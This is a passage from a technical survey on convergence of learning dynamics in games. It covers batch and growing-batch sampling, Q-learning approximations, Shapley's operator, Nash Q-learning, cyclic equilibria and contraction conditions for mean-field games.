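More updates shrink the first term toward zero but do not lower the second, which is the floor of the bound. With $q = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, the floor is 1 at $B = 100$ and 0.1 at $B = 10{,}000$. The same bound holds for the root-mean-square error if $s/\sqrt B$ bounds the root-mean-square size of $e_t$.

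This proof works in any norm, including the sup norm, and requires neither a Moreau envelope nor sampling errors with mean zero. But the bound is pessimistic, because it allows for errors that are all in the same direction. If $F(x) = 0.9x$ in one dimension and the errors are independent with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the long-run standard deviation of $x_t$ is about 0.23, while the floor is 1.

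The constant $s$ depends on what the players observe. Suppose they see the payoffs of all their actions, including those they did not choose. If payoffs lie in an interval of length $R$ and the players keep $d$ estimates in total, then $s = R\sqrt{\log(2d)/2}$ works in the sup norm, which is about $1.6R$ for 100 estimates. Players who see only the payoff of the chosen action need larger batches. In a batch of 100 rounds, an action with probability 0.01 is played once on average and has a 37% chance of not being played at all.

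When successive observations are positively correlated, each one also adds less information. Suppose demand in a market is either high or low and stays at its current level each round with probability 0.9. Averaging demand over 900 rounds is then only about as accurate as averaging 100 independent observations.

With a limited number of rounds, larger batches leave fewer updates. For 100,000 rounds, $q = 0.9$, $s = 1$ and an initial error of 1, the bound is:

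| Batch size | Updates | Initial error left | Floor | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.00003 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2,500 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

### Growing batches remove the floor

Early updates do not need much precision, because the players are still far from equilibrium. Let the $k$-th batch contain $\rho^{-2k}$ rounds, rounded up, for some $\rho$ between $q$ and 1. The sampling error is then at most $s\rho^k$, and the same argument gives

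$$\mathbb{E}\|x_k - x^*\| \le \Big(\|x_0 - x^*\| + \frac{s\rho}{\rho - q}\Big)\rho^k.$$

The error now goes to zero geometrically in the number of updates. The batches up to update $k$ contain about $\rho^{-2k}/(1-\rho^2)$ rounds in total, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Well-chosen shrinking step sizes achieve the same order.

With $q = 0.9$, $\rho = 0.95$, $s = 1$ and an initial error of 1, the bound is $20 \times 0.95^k$. It falls below 0.1 after 104 updates and about 440,000 rounds, and below 0.01 after 149 updates and about 45 million rounds. A fixed batch of about 12,000 rounds reaches 0.1 in roughly 540,000 rounds, but its error floor keeps it from going much lower.

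Batches can also grow too fast. If they double at every update while $q = 0.9$, a tenfold reduction in the error still takes about 22 updates, during which the batch size grows by a factor of almost four million. Slow growth is inefficient too. If the $k$-th batch has $k$ rounds, the error bound falls like $1/\sqrt k$ while the total number of rounds grows like $k^2$, so reducing the bound to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. As with the step sizes $\alpha/(k+h)$, choosing a good schedule requires an upper bound on the modulus.

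### Best responses computed from samples

Players can also use a batch to search for a best response. Lei, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017), in *On Synchronous, Asynchronous, and Randomized Best-Response schemes for computing equilibria*, study games in which each player minimises an expected cost but sees only random samples of its gradient. Player $i$ aims at a proximal best response, which minimises

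$$f_i(x_i, y_{-i}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|x_i - y_i\|^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the expected cost and $y$ is the current profile. The second term penalises large moves.

The contraction assumption concerns a matrix $\Gamma$ with one row and one column per player. Let $\zeta_i$ be the smallest curvature of player $i$'s cost in the player's own strategy, and let $\zeta_{ij}$ be the largest size of the cross derivatives with player $j$'s strategy. Then

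$$\Gamma_{ii} = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \zeta_i}, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} = \frac{\zeta_{ij}}{\mu + \zeta_i}.$$

Lei and colleagues require the Euclidean norm of $\Gamma$, which they call $a$, to be below 1. For the asynchronous variant they require every row sum to be below 1, which is the diagonal-dominance condition $\sum_{j \ne i}\zeta_{ij} < \zeta_i$. The penalty $\mu$ does not affect whether the row sums are below 1, but it slows the contraction. In the Cournot duopoly, the modulus is 1/2 without a penalty and 2/3 with $\mu = 1$. The penalty also gives the players a known lower bound on the curvature of the penalised cost, which they can use to set their step sizes.

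At update $k$, the other players' strategies stay fixed while player $i$ takes

$$\Big\lceil Q_i/\eta^{2(k+1)} \Big\rceil$$

projected gradient steps, each with a fresh sample. The constant $Q_i$ depends on the size of the sampled gradients, the diameter of the strategy set and $\mu$. This makes the root-mean-square error of the response at most $\eta^{k+1}$, so $\eta$ plays the role of $\rho$. If $\eta$ lies between $a$ and 1, the expected distance to the equilibrium falls like $\eta^k$, and each of $N$ players needs at most of order $N/\varepsilon^2$ gradient steps. The players' strategies also converge almost surely. In numerical experiments, Lei and colleagues found that smaller values of $\eta$, which make the batches grow faster, can work better than the theory suggests.

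In the randomised variant, each player updates with some fixed probability and sets the batch size according to how many updates that player has made. The expected error still falls geometrically, but the cost bound is worse. The asynchronous variant also allows players to use outdated information about one another. If every player updates at least once in $m$ periods and information is at most $D$ periods old, the cost bound is of order

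$$\varepsilon^{-2m(1 + \lceil D/m\rceil) - \delta}$$

for any $\delta > 0$. A delay of one period therefore raises the exponent from about 2 to about 4, even if everyone updates in every period. When players take turns in a fixed order without delays, it stays near 2 for any number of players.

The difference comes from the sampling schedules. In the general proof, the batches grow every period, although contraction is guaranteed only over several periods. When players take turns, the batches grow only as fast as the players complete full cycles, so they don't waste samples on precision they can't yet use.

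Growing batches also work for gradient steps. *Distributed Variable Sample-Size Gradient-response and Best-response Schemes for Stochastic Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) has players in strongly monotone games average a geometrically growing number of sampled gradients before each update, with a constant step size. The mean-square error then falls geometrically with the number of updates. *Linearly Convergent Variable Sample-Size Schemes for Stochastic Nash Games* (2018) presents a similar scheme.

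### Bias that averaging leaves behind

Players who average a finite batch still respond to a noisy estimate. If the response is curved, the effects of overestimates and underestimates do not cancel, which biases the average response. For example, the logit player in the section on noise, who responded to single observations, chose the better action with probability 0.74 instead of 0.88. Averaging ten observations before responding reduces this error from 0.14 to about 0.016, and averaging 100 reduces it to about 0.0016. For smooth responses and batches of size $B$, the bias is of order $1/B$, so for large $B$ it is much smaller than the fluctuations, which are of order $1/\sqrt B$. But averaging over many updates removes only the fluctuations, not the bias.

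Let $F_B(x)$ be the average response to a batch drawn at $x$. A large population in which everyone draws a separate batch follows $F_B$ almost exactly, so it can settle at a fixed point of $F_B$ instead of $x^*$. If $F$ is a contraction with factor $q$ and $F_B$ differs from it by at most $b$, this fixed point lies within $b/(1-q)$ of $x^*$.

Best responses are more sensitive than logit responses because they jump from one action to another. Suppose drivers choose between a main road and a shortcut that is faster as long as fewer than 30% take it. In equilibrium, 30% take it. Now suppose each driver observes $k$ others and takes the shortcut if fewer than 30% of them did. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) describes this type of behaviour, whose fixed points are $k$-sampling equilibria.

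With $k = 1$, a driver takes the shortcut unless the one observed driver did. If the share using it is $p$, the new share is $1-p$, so the fixed point is 50%. With $k = 2$, a driver takes it only if neither observed driver did, so $p = (1-p)^2$ and the fixed point is 38%. Even with $k = 101$ it is about 32%. The fixed point stays above 30% because, when the true share is 30%, almost half of all large samples show a lower share, so almost half of the drivers would choose the shortcut. The true share must rise until fewer samples show less than 30%. For large samples, the fixed point exceeds 30% by about $0.24/\sqrt k$, so halving the gap takes four times as many observations.

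When a game has several equilibria, sampling can also change which one the population reaches. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) gives the best response to a sample in a coordination game with two actions. If matching on the first action gives a payoff of 2 and matching on the second gives 1, exact best responders choose the first when more than 1/3 of the population does. An agent who observes two others chooses the first action if at least one of them does. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of the population choosing the first action. The probability exceeds $p$ whenever $0<p<1$, so the population moves to the first action even from a share of 1%.

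Agents may not know the payoffs. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) distinguishes sampling opponents' actions from payoff sampling, in which an agent tries each action against random opponents. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) studies payoff sampling in a game where defecting is always better. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that each agent tests both actions twice and adopts the one with the higher total.

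If a small share $p$ of the population cooperates, an agent that tests cooperation twice meets a cooperator with probability about $2p$. Its two tests of cooperation then earn 3 in total, while two tests of defection usually earn 2. The share of cooperators therefore grows from $p$ to about $2p$, so universal defection is unstable. If agents break ties at random, the population settles at about 26% cooperation. With four or more tests of each action, meeting one cooperator is no longer enough to favor cooperation, and universal defection is stable again.

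### The infinite-batch limit

As $B$ goes to infinity, the sampling error disappears and learning becomes a deterministic map. Suppose logit players move their payoff estimates a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average payoffs in each batch. With infinite batches, the new estimates are $(1-\alpha)z_i(a) + \alpha u_i(a, x_{-i})$, and substituting them into the logit rule gives

$$x_{i}^{\text{new}}(a) \;\propto\; x_i(a)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\alpha\beta u_i(a, x_{-i})}.$$

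The new probabilities depend only on the old probabilities and the current payoffs. The fixed points of the update are the quantal response equilibria. If the logit operator is a contraction with modulus $q$, each update multiplies the distance between two estimates by at most $1-\alpha(1-q)$.

*Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009) studies a rule of this kind. Each player keeps a score for every action, including those not played. At each update, the score loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its value and gains the action's average payoff over the batch. A logit rule with sensitivity $\Gamma$ then turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying the scores by $\lambda$ turns them into payoff estimates, and the rule becomes the damped logit iteration above with $\alpha = \lambda$ and $\beta = \Gamma/\lambda$.

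*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) applies the infinite-batch limit to three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, including Q-learning, in games whose state changes with the players' actions. In one example, a version of matching pennies in which the players sometimes swap roles, Q-learners who care little about the future reach the even mixture after about 600 updates with $\alpha = 0.02$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ they cycle, even though there is no noise. Other combinations of algorithm and settings produce chaos. Larger batches make the target more accurate, but players who take too large a step towards it can still overshoot.

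### Noise can sustain cycles around a stable point

For large finite batches, the strategies fluctuate around the deterministic path with a size of order $1/\sqrt B$. Near a stable fixed point, the covariance matrix $C$ of these fluctuations approximately satisfies

$$C = JCJ^{\top} + D,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the noiseless update and $D$ is the covariance of the noise added at each update. In one dimension this gives a variance of $D/(1-J^2)$, so the fluctuations are large when the noiseless process returns slowly.

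If the eigenvalues of $J$ are complex, the noiseless process spirals inwards. Each batch pushes the strategies away from the fixed point again, and the result can look like a regular cycle. Galla demonstrates this in rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1, 0 and $-1$. The settings correspond to $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 10$, far above the limit $\beta < 1$ from the $\omega\theta$ condition, but small steps still make the even mixture stable. The eigenvalues there are

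$$1 - \alpha \pm \frac{i\alpha\beta}{\sqrt3} = 0.99 \pm 0.058i.$$

Each update shrinks a deviation from the equilibrium by about 0.8% and rotates it by 1/108 of a full turn. With infinite batches, the players therefore spiral into the equilibrium. With batches of ten rounds, the strategies circle the equilibrium roughly once every 108 updates, and the covariance formula gives each action's probability a standard deviation of about 0.067 around its mean of 1/3. With batches of 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation is about 0.007.

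Averages over many runs hide these movements because different runs are at different points of the cycle. In a prisoner's dilemma with batches of ten, Galla's average over 1,000 runs follows the deterministic path, but individual runs keep fluctuating. In such cases the expected position converges, but the process does not converge in mean square.

Bladon and Galla (2011), in *Learning to play public good games*, find similar cycles in a game where several players can contribute to a common pot, take a share without contributing, or abstain for a small fixed payoff. Their approximation assumes large batches, but it still describes the fluctuations well when players update after every round.

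Cycles can also affect who wins. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) analyses matching pennies with a learning rule that reaches the equilibrium when there is no noise. Let $x$ and $y$ be the deviations of the two players' probabilities of heads from $1/2$. The player who wins when the coins match earns $4xy$ on average, so noise that correlates the deviations can favour one player even though both deviations average zero. Sanders and colleagues show that a player can gain this advantage if the two players learn with different parameters.

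When the fixed point is unstable, larger batches only delay the departure from it. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues, 2011) studies two players who choose between an aggressive action (hawk) and a peaceful one (dove). If both start with the same strategy, infinite-batch learning approaches an even mixture. Any sampling noise breaks the symmetry, and one player ends up always playing hawk and the other always dove. The time this takes grows only logarithmically with the batch size. At the learning rate in the paper's simulations, a batch ten times as large delays the departure by about 460 updates in the linear approximation.

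Noise can move players from one stable equilibrium to another. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) simulates Q-learners that start at mutual defection in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better choice only if the other player also cooperates. The learners switch to cooperation sooner when the batches are smaller.

### Batch models and ordinary Q-learning

Researchers have often used the infinite-batch map, or its continuous-time version, as a model of ordinary Q-learning, in which a player updates only the estimate of the action just played after every round. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, test this model in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two players use the logit rule with $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.01$. After playing action $a$ and receiving payoff $r$,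 a player sets

$$z(a) \leftarrow z(a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_b z(b) - z(a)\big),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much weight future payoffs receive.

The batch model predicts that both players end up cooperating with probability 0.227, whatever $\gamma$ is and wherever they start. It updates both of a player's estimates together, so the discount term adds the same amount to each and does not affect the choice between them. The opponent's action changes the advantage of defecting by only 1, from 1 to 2. The logit operator is therefore a contraction with modulus 1/4 when measured by the difference between a player's two estimates. The damped map has modulus 0.9925, so the error shrinks at least tenfold every 306 updates.

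The actual learners match this prediction only partly. With $\gamma = 0$, they take different paths but settle around the same equilibrium. With $\gamma = 0.8$, they eventually oscillate without end, and not around the equilibrium. In one run, the players start with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, seem to settle, and begin to oscillate only after about 70,000 rounds. In another, they start at 0.9 and 0.7 and appear to have learned to cooperate, but the cooperation ends after about two million rounds. The initial level of the estimates also matters, although the batch model does not account for it. If the estimates start around 25, the highest value they could reach, the long cooperative phases do not occur.

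These phases last so long because players rarely test the action they neglect. Mutual cooperation pushes the estimate for cooperating towards $3/(1-0.8) = 15$. If the estimate for defecting is 10 lower, a player defects only about once in 22,000 rounds, so that estimate hardly changes. The oscillations also arise because players update the estimate for an action faster when they play it more often. When one player starts to cooperate more, both of the other player's actions become more valuable, but the other player's estimate for defecting rises faster because they defect more often than they cooperate. The other player then almost stops cooperating, which lowers the first player's payoffs and eventually reverses the roles.

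Goll and colleagues reproduce this behaviour with a deterministic model that multiplies each expected change by the probability of the action, as the mean dynamics of Cominetti and colleagues do. It has the same equilibrium probabilities as the batch model, but the equilibrium is stable only up to about $\gamma = 0.75$. Above that value, a stable cycle surrounds the equilibrium.

The contraction in the batch model does not rule this out, because it concerns only differences between estimates, and such a contraction may not hold when the speeds are unequal. A sup-norm contraction would still hold, but the test for one fails here. The opponent's action can change a player's payoff by $\theta = 4$, so the bound $\omega\theta/2$ is already 2 before the discount term adds $\gamma$. The convergence at $\gamma = 0$ therefore does not follow from the sup-norm test.

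Players who learn in batches can follow the simpler model, but they need many rounds. Goll and colleagues cite earlier work by Barfuss that found good agreement for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, but not for smaller ones. At those sizes, the 306 updates needed for a tenfold reduction take between 306,000 and about three million rounds. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Kaisers and Tuyls introduced in 2010, approximates the same dynamics without batches. Like Bravo's adjusted rule, it takes larger steps for rarely played actions, though only up to a limit.

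## Games with changing states and games with very many players

The Q-learners in the previous section accounted for future payoffs, but they played the same prisoner's dilemma in every round. In a stochastic game, or Markov game, the players' actions also influence which game they play next. Each state $s$ is a game with its own payoffs. If the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$. Players multiply a payoff $t$ rounds from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

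Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in *Stochastic Games* (1953) and used a contraction to solve the two-player zero-sum case, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Shapley's operator

Let $V(s)$ be an estimate of what player 1 can win in total from state $s$ onwards. Adding the current payoff $u(s,a,b)$ gives the entries of an ordinary matrix game,

$$Q_V(s,a,b) = u(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\,V(s').$$

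Every zero-sum matrix game has a value, which is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Shapley's operator replaces each $V(s)$ with the value of the matrix game at $s$:

$$F(V)(s) = \mathrm{val}\; Q_V(s,\cdot,\cdot).$$

This is a sup-norm contraction because the value of a matrix game never moves by more than its largest entry does. Suppose that every entry changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Player 1 can keep using the strategy that was optimal before the change, and it still guarantees the old value minus $\varepsilon$. Player 2 can likewise hold player 1 to the old value plus $\varepsilon$. Replacing $V$ with another estimate $W$ changes only the continuation term, which is $\gamma$ times a weighted average of $V(s') - W(s')$. So no entry changes by more than $\gamma\|V-W\|_\infty$, and

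$$\|F(V) - F(W)\|_\infty \le \gamma\,\|V-W\|_\infty.$$

For example, suppose a seeker and a hider each choose one of two rooms. If they choose the same room, the seeker wins 1 and the game ends. Otherwise they play again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and $0.9V$ elsewhere, so its value is $(1 + 0.9V)/2$. Starting from 0, the estimates are 0.5, 0.725, 0.826, approaching 0.909. Each update multiplies the error by 0.45, half of the 0.9 that the general bound allows.

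With only one player, the value of the matrix is its largest entry, and $F$ becomes the Bellman operator of a Markov decision process. *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* (Li, Adjé and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual stopping rule for iterating this operator, which is the latest-step bound from Banach's theorem with $q = \gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, successive estimates must differ by less than about 0.0001 to guarantee an error below 0.01.

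### Minimax Q-learning

Shapley's operator requires known payoffs and transition probabilities. Michael Littman's minimax Q-learning, from *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994), replaces them with experience. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,b)$ for every state and pair of actions. After observing a payoff $r$ and a next state $s'$, it sets

$$Q(s,a,b) \leftarrow Q(s,a,b) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\,\mathrm{val}\,Q(s',\cdot,\cdot) - Q(s,a,b)\big).$$

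The target is an unbiased observation of a sup-norm contraction because the random next state determines which matrix to evaluate but adds no noise to the matrix itself. This avoids the bias that arises when a logit player responds to a noisy payoff.

The learner updates one entry at a time, which does not prevent convergence under a sup-norm contraction. Tsitsiklis's theorem on asynchronous updates applies because the opponent's action is part of the entry's label, whereas in the payoff-based rule of Cominetti and colleagues it is part of the noise. In 1996, Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved convergence when the players try every pair of actions in every state infinitely often and the step sizes satisfy the classical conditions.

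The opponent can learn at the same time, because the target does not depend on how the opponent currently plays. However, the learner must see the opponent's actions, and the strategy it learns protects against the worst case but does not exploit a weak opponent.

### Equilibrium payoffs can jump

In a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, the natural replacement for the value is each player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. This payoff can change abruptly. Consider the following game, where the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff:

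| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $10,\ \varepsilon$ | $0,\ 0$ |
| Bottom | $9,\ \varepsilon$ | $-1,\ 0$ |

Player 1 always earns 1 more from Top. Player 2 chooses Left if $\varepsilon$ is positive and Right if it is negative. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the only equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 10, and at $\varepsilon = -0.01$ the only equilibrium gives 0. A change of 0.02 in the entries therefore changes player 1's equilibrium payoff by 10, so the last step of Shapley's proof fails. A better rule for choosing among equilibria cannot fix this, because there is only one equilibrium whenever $\varepsilon$ is nonzero.

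In a zero-sum game, if one player is indifferent between two outcomes, so is the other. Here player 2 is almost indifferent between two outcomes that matter a great deal to player 1.

Nash Q-learning, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman developed in 1998 and refined in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003), replaces the minimax value with Nash equilibrium payoffs. Their convergence theorem needs one of two assumptions about the matrix games that arise during learning. Under the first, every game has an outcome that gives all players their highest payoff. When the entries of a game change, a player's highest payoff changes by no more than the largest change in any entry, so the update is still a contraction. Under the second, every game has an equilibrium in which no player would lose if someone else deviated. Each player's payoff there is the most they can guarantee against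 all the others together, so Shapley's argument applies again.

The players must also use these particular equilibria in their updates. The assumptions apply to the estimated games as well as the true one, so they are hard to verify in advance. In Hu and Wellman's experiments with two grid games, learning could converge even when the assumptions failed.

### Value iteration that cycles

Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman proved in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) that the variants of value iteration known at the time, which repeatedly apply an operator to value estimates, fail to find stationary equilibria in some general-sum games. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's choice depends only on the current state. Their counterexamples have only two states, with one player moving in each.

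In one such game, player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The mover either keeps the game in the current state or sends it to the other. With $\gamma = 3/4$, the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are:

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (player 1 moves) | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2 (player 2 moves) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed, non-random choices is an equilibrium. If player 2 keeps, player 1 wants to send. If player 1 sends, player 2 wants to send too, but then player 1 prefers to keep, and player 2 goes back to keeping. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

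Value iteration cannot find these probabilities. Starting from zero, it settles immediately into a pattern that repeats every five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | keep | send | send | keep | keep |
| Player 2 | keep | keep | send | send | keep |

At the stationary equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth exactly 4 to the player who moves, so the values alone do not determine how often to choose each. Zinkevich and coauthors show that, for any game of this type, changing only the payoffs can produce another game with the same equilibrium action values but different equilibrium probabilities.

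The repeating pattern, played in reverse order, is an equilibrium for players who keep track of the round. Value iteration works backwards from the future, so players who follow this order always choose the best action given what happens next, and nobody gains by deviating. Zinkevich and coauthors call this a cyclic equilibrium. They prove that value iteration finds one in a class of games where it misses the stationary equilibria, and it also found one in nearly all of their randomly generated games.

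Li and colleagues bound where learning can end up in games in which only one player's actions affect the state. They treat the effects of changing opponents as costs that vary within known limits. Their operator takes a set of possible value estimates and returns every estimate that some permitted cost could produce. It is a contraction in the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. The sets therefore converge to a unique limit, which provides the bound and contains the players' equilibrium values. If the cost per round can vary by $w$, the values in the limit set vary by at most $w/(1-\gamma)$, or $10w$ when $\gamma = 0.9$.

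### Fixed beliefs and simultaneous responses

Garrido-Merchán explains that a learner who ignores the other players faces a Markov decision process while those players' strategies stay fixed, but not while they are also learning. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) obtain a contraction only for the case of fixed strategies. Each player holds a belief about how the opponents behave in each state and chooses the best policy against that belief, with an entropy bonus weighted by $1/\beta$. For a fixed belief, the operator that updates the player's values is a sup-norm contraction with modulus $\gamma$, so it has exactly one fixed point. The best policy is the logit response to the resulting action values.

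When all players respond to one another, their beliefs also change. Let $K$ bound how much a player's action values change per unit change in the belief. Wang and Wu show that the response changes by at most $\beta K/2$ times the change in belief. The joint response is therefore continuous and has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. The joint response is a contraction if $\beta K < 2$, but this condition is very restrictive because their bound $K$ is at least $K_U/(1-\gamma)$, where $K_U$ measures how strongly a belief affects the current payoff alone.

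For example, let two players have two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, with $K_U = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The contraction test then requires $\beta < 0.2$. To guarantee that nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, Wang and Wu require $\beta$ to be at least $2\log 2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon$ is above 69, but total discounted payoffs never exceed 10, so the guarantee would hold whatever the players did.

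The paper's main application shows that the joint response can have several fixed points. In repeated Cournot competition, patient firms that observe past outputs accurately can sustain either the one-shot equilibrium or a more profitable collusive one. Both equilibria are strict, so at large $\beta$ the joint response has a fixed point near each and cannot be a contraction. Wang and Wu let the firms test their beliefs against data and replace rejected beliefs at random. Firms also occasionally replace accepted beliefs, and less profitable firms do so more often. When testing errors and replacements of accepted beliefs become rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the profit of the least profitable firm, as judged by the firms' own beliefs. With patient firms, long memories, accurate monitoring and suitable learning settings, these equilibria are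 collusive.

### A column-sum test for sticky prices

Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study games with a continuous state in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. In their main example, Cournot firms face a price that adjusts gradually,

$$p_{t+1} = \tau p_t + (1-\tau)\Big(a - b\sum_m y_m\Big) + \text{noise},$$

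where $y_m$ is the output of firm $m$ and $\tau$ is the stickiness of the price. Each firm uses a linear rule $y_m = c_m - g_m p_t$. The firms do not know that they have competitors. Each observes only the price and its own output, estimates a model of a market with a single firm, and then computes its best rule.

The estimates misdescribe the market, but they include the rivals' average effect on the price, so each firm computes a noisy best response to the rules its rivals have just used. This is batch learning with growing batches, and it converges if, for some constant $\zeta < 1$, the best-response map takes every profile of rules to one at most $\zeta$ times as far from the equilibrium. This condition is weaker than a contraction because Chu and colleagues need the bound only for distances to the equilibrium, not for distances between any two profiles.

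Their sufficient condition for the slopes $g_m$ is

$$(1-\tau)\,b \sum_{j \ne m} L_j < 1 \quad \text{for every firm } m,$$

where $L_j$ bounds how strongly firm $j$'s slope reacts to a change in how persistent the price seems. The term for firm $j$ bounds the influence of $g_m$ on firm $j$'s response. The row-sum test adds up all the influences on one firm, while this condition adds up the influences of one firm on all the others. These are column sums, which give a contraction when we add the players' distances instead of taking the largest. If the firms are identical, the two tests coincide.

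A similar condition applies to the intercepts $c_m$. The best slope depends only on the rivals' slopes, but the best intercept depends on their slopes and intercepts. Giving the slopes a large enough weight in the distance keeps this one-way effect from breaking the contraction, as with the weights in the row-sum test. In one simulated duopoly with $\tau = 0.2$, the column sum for the slopes is about 0.17. The formula for $\zeta$ gives 0.58, halfway between the column sum and 1, because it allows for the effect of slopes on intercepts.

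Firms also have to vary their output at random to learn how it affects the price. If $\zeta$ is small enough and this variation shrinks at the rate that is best for a single learner, the error after $t$ periods falls roughly like $t^{-1/4}$. With a larger $\zeta$, the number of updates limits how fast the error falls. For example, if each batch is twice as long as the last and $\zeta = 0.9$, the error falls only like $t^{-0.15}$.

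With four firms and a steeper demand curve, Chu and colleagues find a single equilibrium numerically, but the best-response map has spectral radius 1.12 there. All 200 simulated runs end up alternating between two profiles, each the best response to the other.

### One player against a population

A mean-field game simplifies a game with very many players by modeling one representative player, who chooses a policy, and replacing the other players with their distribution over states. No single player affects this distribution. If one player's switch changes another's payoff by at most $1/(N-1)$, the condition $\omega\theta < 2$ from the section on logit response becomes $\beta < 2$ for any $N$, so a contraction can persist as the number of players goes to infinity.

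The operator $F = \Psi \circ \Phi$ combines two maps. The map $\Phi$ takes a population distribution $m$ to the best policy against it, and $\Psi$ takes a policy to the population that results when everyone uses it. A fixed point of $F$ is a mean-field equilibrium. Cui and Koeppl (2021) prove in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if payoffs and transitions change continuously with the population, such an equilibrium is an approximate Nash equilibrium when the number of players is finite but large.

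If $\Phi$ stretches distances by at most $L_\Phi$ and $\Psi$ by at most $L_\Psi$, then

$$\|F(m) - F(m')\| \le L_\Psi L_\Phi\,\|m-m'\|,$$

so the operator is a contraction if the product of the two constants is below 1. One of them may exceed 1 if the other compensates.

### Finite games need regularisation

Many papers on mean-field games assume this contraction. Cui and Koeppl show that the assumption fails in almost every game with finitely many states, actions and rounds if players choose exact best responses. The usual rules for choosing a best action, such as taking the first one or mixing evenly between tied actions, can produce only finitely many policies, so the operator has only finitely many possible outputs. Every contraction is continuous, and a continuous map from a connected set, such as the set of population distributions, to a finite set must be constant. The operator can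 therefore be a contraction only if it always returns the same population.

Their example is the restaurant game from the section on logit response, with left and right in place of the two restaurants. With exact best responses, any uneven start leads the whole population to switch sides together every round.

Cui and Koeppl replace the best policy with a logit policy at temperature $\eta = 1/\beta$, which can also favour the actions of a chosen reference policy, or prior. Let $K_Q$ bound how much action values change with the population. With $n$ actions and a uniform prior, their operator is a contraction if

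$$\eta > \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,K_Q L_\Psi.$$

An uneven prior raises the bound further. The covariance formula for softmax gives a much weaker requirement. If action values change by at most $h$, the total variation distance between the old and new choice probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is at most $h/(2\eta)$. It is therefore enough that

$$\eta > \tfrac12 K_Q L_\Psi,$$

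for any number of actions and any prior, since a prior only adds a constant to each action's value. With ten actions, this is 90 times weaker than the original condition. In the left-right game both constants are 1, so the requirement is $\eta > 1/2$. This matches the limit $\beta = 2$ beyond which the iteration stopped converging in the restaurant example.

Cui and Koeppl report that iteration often still converges in practice at temperatures low enough to approximate an exact equilibrium well. They also propose solving the game at a high temperature and then using the solution as the prior for the next solve. If a solution equals its own prior, all actions in each state have equal value, so the regularisation no longer distorts the choice. The contraction guarantees that each of these problems has a solution that iteration can find, but not that the sequence of priors converges.

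Later papers differ in whether they assume the contraction or prove it. *A Single Online Agent Can Efficiently Learn Mean Field Games* (2024) assumes that the combined operator is a contraction and allows either greedy or softmax policies. Cui and Koeppl's argument implies that the greedy version can satisfy this assumption only if the operator is constant.

*Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves that the population map is a contraction for softmax policies, so the population converges geometrically to a unique equilibrium distribution. The equilibrium policy is also unique in every state the population visits.

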